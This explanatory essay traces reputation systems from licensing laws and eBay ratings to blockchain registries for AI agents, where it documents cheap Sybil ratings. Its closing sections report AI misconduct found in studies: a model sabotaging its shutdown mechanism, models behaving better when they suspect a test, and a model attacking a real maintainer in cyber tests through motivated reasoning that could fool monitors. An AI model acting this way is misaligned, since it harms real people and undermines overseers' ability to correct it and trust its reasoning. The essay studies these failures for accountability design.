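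If states that licensed midwives had also been improving hygiene in other ways, deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too when the laws took effect, but they did not. Before the laws, maternal deaths were not falling faster in those states than elsewhere. Data from 539 towns and cities, some of which passed their own rules, showed a similar drop in maternal deaths of 6.7 percent once the researchers allowed for each place's existing trend.

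The result is good evidence that these laws saved lives, but not that they did so by keeping people out of the occupation. Of the 18 states with data from before and after the law, eight required only basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer for a midwife's licence. Even these licences reduced deaths by about 5 percent. The reduction seemed larger where midwives had to graduate from a recognised school, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may have come from teaching midwives to keep clean and to call a doctor when something went wrong.

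The motives behind the laws were also mixed. Doctors led the campaign against midwives and blamed them for childbed fever, the infection that caused nearly half of all deaths related to childbirth. But studies from the period found that mothers died more often under doctors than under trained midwives. Doctors may have attended more of the difficult births, but they also went from patients with infectious diseases to women in labour, and they used forceps too often. A profession can therefore campaign for a law partly to weaken its competitors, and the law can still protect the public.

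Tightening the rules in an occupation that already has licences seems to achieve less. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of US Air Force recruits by Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle. Recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, though basic dental work cost more in those states. Another study found that preventing nurse practitioners from prescribing certain drugs had no measurable effect on infant mortality but was associated with more expensive check-ups for children.

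### Coverage, wages and customers

Licensing has spread far beyond medicine. Plemmons and Timmons, in *Occupational Licensing*, report that about 5 percent of American workers needed a licence in the early 1950s, compared with about 22 percent today. Survey estimates vary, partly because the questions differ. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, commissioned a national survey and found that 29 percent of workers had a licence.

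They also found that licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than otherwise similar unlicensed workers, while government certification had a much smaller effect on pay. This fits Friedman's view that licences raise wages by restricting competition. But a survey can't fully separate the effect of a licence from the ability and training of the people who get one, and some of the extra pay may reflect better work.

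*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2019) tried to weigh the harms of licensing against its benefits by studying occupations that some states license and others do not. It found that licensing raised wages and working hours but reduced the number of people employed. On average, workers and customers together lost an amount equal to 12 percent of the occupation's total value to them. This is strong evidence against many of the licences that only some states require, but it provides little evidence about licensing doctors, which every state does.

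Higher pay can also make the threat of losing a licence a stronger deterrent. If a licensed electrician earns $10,000 a year more than they could in other work and δ is 0.9 from one year to the next, losing the licence costs them $90,000 in future earnings. In the Maghribi model, merchants similarly paid agents enough to make the job worth keeping. But the threat works only if the board is likely to find out about bad work and act on it. Otherwise, customers pay the higher price even though the electrician has little reason to fear losing the licence.

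Customers don't always pay much attention to licences. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large website where people hire professionals for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests posted in 2015, according to the trade magazine JLC. The site showed each professional's reviews and whether it had verified their licence. Reviews influenced customers' hiring choices more than verified licences did, and a separate survey of consumers supported this finding.

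The researchers also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser rules. Where rules were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers did not leave better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

This is a serious problem for licensing in jobs such as painting, where the customer can see the result, but less of one for wiring. A customer may give five stars to a friendly electrician who finished early, and find out about the bad connection behind the wall only when it starts a fire years later. The best argument for licensing concerns this kind of harm, which ratings miss because customers don't notice it in time. Some customers may also ignore licences because they assume the law already keeps unqualified people out.

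### Doctors who moved to another state

A state board's authority stops at the state line. The practitioners who left Illinois after 1877 could look for patients in a state with no licensing law. A century later every state had one, but a doctor who lost a licence in one state could often keep working under a licence from another.

Michael Swango was an extreme case. He went to prison in Illinois in 1985 for poisoning his co-workers. In 1992 he got a hospital training post in South Dakota by claiming he had been convicted over a fight, and in 1993 he got another in New York, where he murdered patients. James Stewart tells the story in *Blind Eye* (1999).

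Congress had tried to deal with such doctors in 1986 by passing a law to create the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in September 1990. State boards must report disciplinary action against doctors to it, and insurers must report malpractice payments. Hospitals must report any restriction on a doctor's right to treat patients that lasts more than 30 days, and any doctor who resigns to avoid an investigation. They must also check the data bank before they give a doctor the right to practise there, and again every two years. Hospitals could not have learned of Swango's conviction from the data bank, because it collected only actions taken after it opened.

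Before the data bank opened, the federal government predicted that hospitals would file 5,000 reports a year. In 2009 the consumer group Public Citizen found that they had averaged about 650, and that almost half of US hospitals had never reported a doctor. Some small hospitals may have had nothing to report, but this is unlikely to be true of almost half the hospitals in the country over 17 years.

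Hospitals have good reasons not to report a doctor, since the doctor can sue and the benefit goes mainly to the next hospital and its patients. The 1986 law tried to change this by protecting hospitals from claims for damages when they discipline doctors fairly. Hospitals that fail to report can lose that protection. But a hospital can legally avoid reporting a suspension by limiting it to 30 days. Similarly, a malpractice settlement paid only in the hospital's name does not have to appear under the doctor's.

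State boards' reports are easier to check, since boards publish most of their disciplinary orders and anyone can compare the reports with the orders. These reports have not always been complete either. In 2010 the news organisation ProPublica reported that federal records of boards' actions against nurses and other health workers were missing serious cases, probably involving thousands of people.

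Even a complete record would help only if boards acted on it. In 2011 Public Citizen looked at 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had reported restricting or removing their right to treat patients. State boards had taken no action against 5,887 of them, or 55 percent. Patients could not look these doctors up in the data bank, because the law keeps the names secret from the public.

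## Online ratings and AI-agent registries, 1995 to 2026

On eBay, an auction site that opened in 1995, a buyer usually pays a stranger and then waits for the goods. The two may never deal with each other again, and few people would sue over a disappointing $15 purchase. eBay instead asks them to rate each other. Unlike the doctors' data bank, it shows a seller's score to anyone who opens a listing.

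In the early 2000s, two eBay users could rate each other only if they had completed an auction together. Each could give the other a 1, a 0 or a −1 and add a line of text. A user's score was the number of people who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. New users had a picture of sunglasses next to their name for 30 days.

About half of buyers left a rating, even though a rating helps later buyers and does nothing for the person who writes it. They may have done so out of courtesy, the way people say thank you.

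### What an established name was worth

Sellers with high scores may get better prices because of the score, or because they also write better descriptions and stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated these explanations with the help of John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000. Swanson put together 200 pairs of similar lots and opened seven new accounts. He listed one lot from each pair under his established name and the other under a new one, assigned at random. He listed the two in different weeks so that buyers would not notice the experiment.

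The established name sold 63 percent of its lots and the new names sold 56 percent. Buyers were willing to pay the established name about 8.1 percent more, or roughly $1.20 on a $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to almost 19 percent. Some of the difference may have come from old customers. About 17 percent of the people who bid on the established name's lots had rated Swanson before the experiment, compared with 11 percent for the new names.

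A premium of $1.20 per lot can be enough to keep a seller honest. A seller who takes $15 and sends nothing gains at most $15. If that fraud destroyed the seller's good name, the seller would lose the $1.20 premium on every later lot, so honesty would be more profitable for anyone who expected to sell at least 13 more.

One fraud probably would not destroy it, though. In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and gave each account one or two bad ratings. Swanson then listed 35 more pairs of lots. The accounts with bad ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no clear difference in price. A sample this small could have missed a modest effect.

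Buyers had good reason to care about a bad rating. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, those with a clean record got a neutral or negative rating on 0.7 percent of sales, while those who already had one got another on 2.5 percent. Resnick and colleagues suspect, however, that most buyers looked only at the total score without opening the details. They cite a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, which found that the percentage of bad ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

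### Why so few people complained

Sellers received a bad rating on only about 1 percent of sales, probably partly because buyers feared retaliation. Wolitzky describes a study of eBay sales in 2006 and 2007 by Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels. In those sales, sellers often rated a buyer shortly after the buyer had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. A cheated buyer who complained could therefore expect a bad rating in return. In 2008 eBay switched to a system in which, in effect, only sellers are rated.

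Sellers could also pay buyers not to leave negative comments. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention an eBay seller who, after a sale went wrong by accident, sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment. The payment more than compensated the buyer but left the next buyer without a warning.

### Whitewashing and newcomers' dues

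An eBay seller with a terrible score could register under a new name and start from zero. Escaping a bad record this way is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick quote a 1998 news report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which banished her too. She was last heard from in another group, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS.

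People respond by distrusting newcomers, which is hard on the honest ones. After an impostor deceived an online group for parents of premature babies, its members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, but the suspicion put some newcomers off.

Friedman and Resnick used a prisoner's dilemma to work out how much of this distrust is unavoidable. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2 instead of 1, and the partner loses 1. Traders change partners every round and can see the whole history of any name. Each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the traders.

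Traders can all be honest and punish only those who break the rules if names are permanent, but if new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Traders could threaten to cheat everyone forever after a single fraud, but one mistake or one malicious trader would then ruin the whole market, as with Kandori's spreading retaliation.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer who meets an established trader deals honestly, and the established trader cheats them about half the time. Being cheated leaves the newcomer 2 points worse off than an honest deal would, so the dues average 1 point. An established trader who cheats another established trader gains 1 point but then owes the same dues under a new name, so cheating brings no net gain.

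Honest newcomers pay as well, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Each time an established trader collects dues, the newcomer loses 2 and the trader gains only 1, so some of the value disappears. If x is the share of traders who leave each round, average earnings are

1 − x/(2 − x).

This is about 0.95 if 10 percent leave each round and 0.89 if 20 percent do, compared with 1 if names were permanent. Friedman and Resnick prove that as long as new names are free, no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes.

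In practice, newcomers often trade on worse terms than people with established reputations. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but sent them to established buyers at once. When people swapped cards for the game *Magic* by post, the trader without a reputation had to send first.

A fee for each new name would also deter whitewashing, and the money would not be wasted. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest people who can't afford it. A refundable bond avoids some of this problem, but someone needs the authority to decide who forfeits it.

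Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" name. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies only one name for them in each online community. Encryption can stop the intermediary from learning which name it has certified. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, but the signer never sees the name written there. Other members can trust a newcomer who has such a name, because a bad record would be permanent.

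### How much a new name has to cost

Milgrom and colleagues' medieval judge, who could not force anyone to pay, kept traders honest by recording unpaid judgments. Their model does not let traders change names, but it is easy to extend. Let κ be the full cost of a new name, including any fee, any dues and the business lost while building a new reputation. A cheat who loses a case can now pay the judgment, which costs f(J), or ignore it and return under a new name, which costs κ. The cheat will pay only if

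f(J) ≤ κ.

As before, deterrence also requires f(J) to be at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating. Some award can meet both conditions only if

κ ≥ α − 1.

A new name therefore has to cost at least as much as a cheat gains from one fraud. If an honest deal earns $10 and cheating earns $70, a new name has to cost at least $60. If it costs $5, a cheat will change names rather than pay a judgment of more than $5, so each fraud leaves the cheat at least $55 ahead, however large the judgment is.

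Friedman and Resnick's dues fit this rule. In their model, the extra profit from cheating is 1, and the average loss from the dues is also 1.

The rule also means that a fixed price for a name protects only deals up to a certain size. A name that costs $60 is enough to protect against a fraud that gains $60, but not one that gains $6,000.

### Registries for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a three-part standard for keeping records about AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company decides who may use it. Developers proposed the standard in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

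- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients. Each rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime".
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who runs the same task again.

An agent's number is a transferable token, so someone could buy the agent's good ratings along with its number, much as American borrowers once bought a place on a stranger's credit card account.

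Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that people registered the first 10,000 agents in under eight hours. These agents belonged to 394 wallets, or blockchain accounts, and ten of the wallets held more than half of them. Of the 10,000 agents, 2,144 had a link to a description, and only 72 of the links led to a readable file.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group of 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) by 13 May 2026. The share with a valid file listing at least one service was 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base. The share offering a working service may be even lower, since a listed service might not work. The researchers found no validation registry operating on any of the three blockchains.

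Many of the empty entries are probably harmless. Some companies register names in bulk and then hand them out to customers, and reserving a name before an agent is ready is not dishonest. But the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are for hire. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a figure of more than 550,000 registrations by October 2026.

### Fake ratings for less than a cent

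eBay required a completed auction before a rating, but ERC-8004 lets anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator rate the agent without having used it. The owner can get round this restriction by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. They also found that only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had sent anyone the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly accept.

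The ratings are also hard to compare. Some reviewers score agents out of 5, others score them out of 100, and others enter 1 for yes and 0 for no. Hundreds of ratings on Base appear to record an agent's revenue in dollars. Reviewers use different scales even under the same label, so an average of 40 has no clear meaning.

The registry can average an agent's ratings, but it sets almost no limit on how large or small one rating can be. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

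(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that down to zero. An honest customer who gave the agent 0 out of 100 would lower it only to about 99.8.

A limit of 100 would prevent such extreme ratings, but an owner could still add several perfect scores. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more of 100 to reach an average of 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one perfect score to reach 90. The transaction fee for one rating was typically 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

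The agents on Base did not handle much money either. Among those whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received about 70 cents in total, which is still about 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many to fake ratings or votes. To look for such attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to the wallet that first sent it money, and flagged reviewers whose wallets shared a source. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base.

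A shared funding source does not prove that one person controls all the wallets, since a company might fund wallets for many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also behaved suspiciously, working through long lists of agents and giving many of them the same scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

Removing the flagged reviewers would leave 15.8 percent of rated agents on Ethereum with no ratings, compared with 77.9 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 percent on Base. Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged reviewers raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

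### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

Even an accurate rating may not keep an agent honest. In the earlier models, a trader with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that such a trader can also steal more, because clients entrust more money to an agent with a good record.

In their model, an agent handles clients' money and earns a fee on each dollar. It can instead steal part of the money, abandon its reputation and pay to start again. In their main numerical example, the fee is 6 percent and the agent can steal 70 percent. Suppose starting again costs $50 and δ is 0.9, so a steady income is worth ten times what it brings in one round.

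An agent that handles $400 a round can steal $280 and keep $230 after paying to start again. Its fees are $24 a round, worth $240 in total, so it stays honest. If a better reputation lets it handle $1,000 a round, it can steal $700 and keep $650, while its fees are worth only $600, so it steals. These figures exclude the small amount it would earn after starting again and are based on reputations otherwise changing very slowly.

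A more patient agent does not have this problem. With δ at 0.95, the fees on $1,000 a round are worth $1,200, and a larger business makes honesty more attractive. In general, a growing business increases the temptation if the share the agent can steal is more than

f/(1 − δ),

where f is the fee per dollar. This is the value of all the fees the agent would earn on each dollar of business if it stayed honest.

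### Making agents put up a stake

One remedy is to make the agent deposit money, called a stake, that it loses if it steals. The stake can grow with the agent's business, so abandoning a name costs more as the possible theft gets larger.

Gatta and colleagues first work out how large the stake must be for an agent that cares only about the current round. Let θ be the share of clients' money it can steal, V the most money it can attract in a round, and s the stake per dollar of business. Tying up a dollar of stake for a round costs a, because the agent could have invested it elsewhere. Theft earns (θ − s)V − κ, and honest work earns (f − as)V if good work costs the agent nothing extra. Theft does not pay if

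s ≥ (θ − f − κ/V)/(1 − a).

With V at $1,000, a at 0.05 and the other figures as before, this gives 0.59/0.95, or about 0.62, so the agent would have to stake about $621. It could then steal $700, but it would lose the stake and pay $50 to start again, leaving $29. Honest work would also leave $29, from a $60 fee minus the $31 cost of tying up the stake.

An agent that expects to stay in business needs a much smaller stake. With δ at 0.9, a little over $100 is enough to keep the $1,000 agent honest. But clients can't see how long an agent plans to stay, and they most need protection from agents that are about to disappear.

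The model assumes that a thief always loses the stake. If clients could prove only half of the thefts, an agent that cared only about the current round would have to stake about $1,311, which is more than the money it handles. Staking therefore still depends on a reliable judge. ERC-8183, a related standard proposed in February 2026, gives a similar role to an evaluator. The client pays in advance, and the evaluator decides whether the money goes to the agent or back to the client. The agent has less to steal under this arrangement, but the evaluator could take bribes for its decision.

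Stakes have other drawbacks. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake never makes an honest agent work harder and may make it work less hard, because new business becomes less profitable. If tying up the money is expensive enough, a larger stake can even make theft more tempting for some agents, though within the model's limits it does not turn an honest agent into a thief.

### Proposed repairs

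Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to ERC-8004. Each label should have a fixed scale, and the registry should use the median rating instead of the average. It should limit how much any one reviewer, or any group funded by the same source, can affect a score. Reviewers should have to show that they paid for a service or assigned a task, and ratings with more influence should cost more.

A fixed scale would give ratings a common meaning. Using the median would stop a single absurd rating from ruining an agent's score, but it would not stop a crowd of fake reviewers from distorting it. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 percent of the ratings on Base, so the median there would mostly reflect theirs.

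Proof of payment is harder to fake, but an owner could pay their own agent from another wallet and get the money back, minus the fees. They could also fund each wallet from a different source so the wallets aren't grouped together. Xiong and colleagues did not build or test these repairs, and they say researchers still need to test them against people who adapt to them.

Zhang and colleagues instead try to limit how much fake reviewers can steal. In AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust to particular other agents. A payment can go through only along a chain of agents with enough trust left to cover it. Suppose honest agents have extended trust to a dishonest group through two links worth $10 each. Even if the group creates thousands of false identities that vouch for one another, honest agents can't have more than $20 at risk with it at any one time.

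The chain works a little like the contacts that connected Maghribi merchants, except that each link has a price limit. A payment temporarily uses up trust along the chain. A good rating restores that trust, while a bad rating removes it permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit.

AgentValve's checks cost about 4 to 21 cents for a typical payment on Ethereum, which is a lot for an agent that sells answers for a few cents each. The system also has to start with a set of agents that everyone assumes are honest. A new agent that wants to sell services still has to pay one of these agents for its first link.

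## What changes when one AI model runs as millions of copies

An agent's number in the ERC-8004 registry doesn't show which model the agent uses. Its owner could earn good ratings with a reliable model and then secretly replace it with a malicious one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes catching such swaps by checking whether an agent still behaves like the model its owner registered.

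Thousands of copies can also share one ID number. Nothing ties an AI record to one copy the way a fingerprint ties a criminal record to one person. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for identifying AI agents, explains that people can copy a model file or an access key without limit, and no cryptographic check can tell the copies apart. Secure hardware can tie a credential to one protected environment, which makes copying harder, but someone can set up the same environment on other machines.

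### Five possible bearers

A record of an AI system's conduct could belong to a single instance, a deployed agent, a model version, the deployer or the developer. A deployed agent here means a model version with the instructions and tools a deployer has given it, and one agent may run as thousands of instances at once.

| Bearer | Does it last? | Can outsiders tell it apart from others? | Does a sanction change later conduct? |
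|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Often only until the task ends | Rarely, since copies can present the same credentials | Shutting it down stops one copy and leaves the rest as they were |
| Deployed agent | As long as the deployer keeps it, though its instructions can change at any time | By its access key, unless someone shares or steals the key | Removing a tool or permission limits every copy of the agent |
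| Model version | The weights stay the same until the developer retires them | The developer can check the weights, but a customer usually has to trust the label | Withdrawing it stops its use, but a fine does not alter its weights |
| Deployer | Usually for years | Yes, if someone can trace the agent to it | It can change the instructions, the tools or the supplier |
| Developer | Usually for years | Yes, though other people may have modified a model it released openly | It can retrain the model or add safeguards |

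A merchant who pays a fine remembers it and may be more careful next time. But a fine or a bad rating doesn't change how a model version responds unless someone retrains it, which creates a new version, or tells its instances about the penalty. It may therefore be better to collect evidence about the version, since all its copies have the same weights, but to fine the company, which has money and can make changes.

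Linking an AI agent to whoever is legally responsible for it is a legal problem as well as a technical one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Developers face claims too. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

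### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the identification problem in two. "Thin" identity ties each action by an AI to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved.

Thin identity is already difficult to establish when agents delegate to other agents. Existing standards work fairly well when a person authorises one agent directly. But if that agent passes the job to a second, and the second to a third, Otsuka and colleagues find that no protocol in use can prove which human authorised the final action. Many organisations have not taken the first step of giving agents their own identities. In an industry survey they cite, only 21.9 percent had done so, and 45.6 percent ran agents on shared keys.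 If ten agents use one key, the log shows that one of them acted but not which.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity would not be enough even if it worked perfectly, since the responsible person might be abroad or have no money. They compare relying on it alone to a law that punished Wal-Mart, but not the employee, for an employee's killing spree. Under such a law, the employee could most easily prevent the killings but would have no legal reason to do so.

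The comparison assumes that an AI would respond to a penalty roughly as an employee would, and that someone can identify which AI to penalise. Identical weights do not settle which AI that is. Suppose a user tells one copy of Claude to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The copies might cooperate, since either flight would help the user, or each might try to make its own booking. Copies may also care less about their own survival than people do, if other copies can carry on their work.

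There is a little evidence on whether AI models care about their copies. Palisade Research, whose experiments Arbel and colleagues describe, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in their instructions that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. But the added sentence also told the models that the shutdown was permanent, which alone might have changed their behavior.

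### The Algorithmic Corporation

The proposed solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public registry would list its owners and the codes needed to check its digital signature.

One or more AIs would hold the A-corp's master key and could issue limited permissions to others. One instance might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the limit, and would not need to know whether two instances were "the same" agent. Any act under a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not escape liability by blaming a rogue copy.

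This would provide thin identity, because every signed act can be traced to a registered owner. Arbel and colleagues argue that thick identity would then develop without anyone looking inside the AIs. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, so an AI that holds the master key has a strong reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals. Others could waste the A-corp's assets or make it liable for damages. For example, Istanbul-Claude might let Copenhagen-Claude book the taxi to the airport but not the flight. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and those that survived would tend to behave like single agents with consistent goals.

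Arbel and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that penalties can't influence AIs, because AIs feel no fear or desire. They reply that penalties can influence any AI that acts as if it were pursuing a goal, because losing resources makes the goal harder to reach. The second is that an AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to do serious harm, and that an A-corp would help it gather them. They reply that authorities could monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that an AI with a legal way to pursue its goals has less to gain from breaking the law. The third is that A-corps might come to control much of the economy at humans' expense. They reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that voters could tax A-corps or keep them out of critical sectors.

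Other scholars reject the basic idea. Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl want responsibility to stay with people and the firms that deploy agents.

If the AIs' goals differ from those of the A-corp's owner, the owner can take out all the money and close the company, a problem Arbel and colleagues mention only in a footnote. An AI that expects this has less reason to protect the assets. Limited liability also weakens the owner's incentives. Someone who puts $1,000 into an A-corp that could do $1 million of damage normally risks only the $1,000, although courts can sometimes make owners pay more if a company has too little capital or is a front for fraud. Bankruptcy removes a badly run A-corp only after it has done its damage.

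Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check the AI's credentials, and a money launderer would prefer not to check them. They want the law to require A-corps for AIs that take significant actions in public, and to make businesses check that the AIs they deal with are registered.

### How much one copy's conduct reveals about the rest

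Copying a model makes it harder to decide whom to punish, but much easier to learn how the model behaves. Each task that one copy completes is evidence about every copy of the same version, whereas one electrician's careful work is only weak evidence about another electrician.

Suppose a version has done n comparable tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

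(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 300 tasks without a failure, the failure rate is probably no more than 1 percent, and after 3 million it is probably no more than one in a million. A person who did ten such tasks every working day would need about 1,200 years to build a record of 3 million, but a million copies could do it with three tasks each. A record with a failure in it would still be useful, since one failure in 300 tasks raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

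This assumes that someone notices every failure. If checks catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it can be to search a record of this size. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. That scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

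About 98 percent of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so those instances of Claude probably had no opportunity to break into systems. Dividing four by 481 million to get a rate of one break-in per 120 million tasks would therefore be misleading. Results could be very different when Claude had the opportunity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. Neither figure predicts how often Claude would misbehave in an ordinary task such as booking flights.

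A small change of version can affect a model's behaviour as much as a change of task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, compared with 0.3 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. All three come from Anthropic, so a single record for the developer would have hidden the difference.

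Failures can also come in clusters. Across all the models in the July tests, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but most came from one sustained effort by one agent. Clustering also makes a clean record weaker evidence. Suppose 3 million tasks consist of 3,000 batches of 1,000, and each batch uses one set of instructions that makes either every copy fail or none. A clean record then amounts to only 3,000 independent tests, so the upper bound on the failure rate is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. A thousand customers could also suffer the same failure on the same morning, which is unlikely with a thousand separate electricians.

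The hardest problem is a model that behaves better when it suspects a test. If a model recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in all of them, 3 million clean tests give at most as much evidence as 300,000 tests it doesn't recognise. In only 2 percent of the simulated challenge runs, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that its alignment might be under test. Anthropic's newer models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at spotting a test.

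### Why records need rates

If a million copies of a model each do 100 tasks a day and fail once in a million tasks, they will produce 100 failures a day. A rule that banned a model after its third offence would ban this one in about 43 minutes. A rival with 1,000 copies, each doing the same number of tasks but failing once in 10,000, would produce ten failures a day. Counting offences makes the first model look ten times worse, although it is 100 times more reliable per task.

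A useful record therefore has to include the number of tasks as well as the number of failures. The tasks also have to be of the same kind. If all 100 failures happened in the 1 million tasks that involved payments, the failure rate for payments was one in 10,000, and counting the other 99 million tasks made it look 100 times lower. A company that wanted a better score could add easy tasks. Outsiders may struggle to detect this, because the companies that run the model usually hold the figures.

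The total number of failures still matters for some decisions. A customer choosing an agent needs the failure rate, but a regulator may reasonably object to 100 people losing money every day, even if that rate is low.

### Replaying an incident

If researchers have a model's weights and a log of what it did, they can put it back in nearly the same situation, with no memory of what happened, and change one fact to see whether it acts differently. A court can't do this with a defendant.

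During one of the July runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. A human defendant in this position might claim to have made an honest mistake, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it.

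Järviniemi and colleagues tested that explanation by editing the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during its long task. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 steps, with another program simulating the results so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone real.

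If an honest mistake had caused the attack, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules, but it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 edits. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, its bad arguments always favoured the answer that would permit the attack. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Such reasoning could also mislead a monitor that reads it to decide whether the model's actions are acceptable.

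Replay also let the researchers put other models in the same position. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, but they have to imagine the answer. Six of the seven models tested, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never did. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

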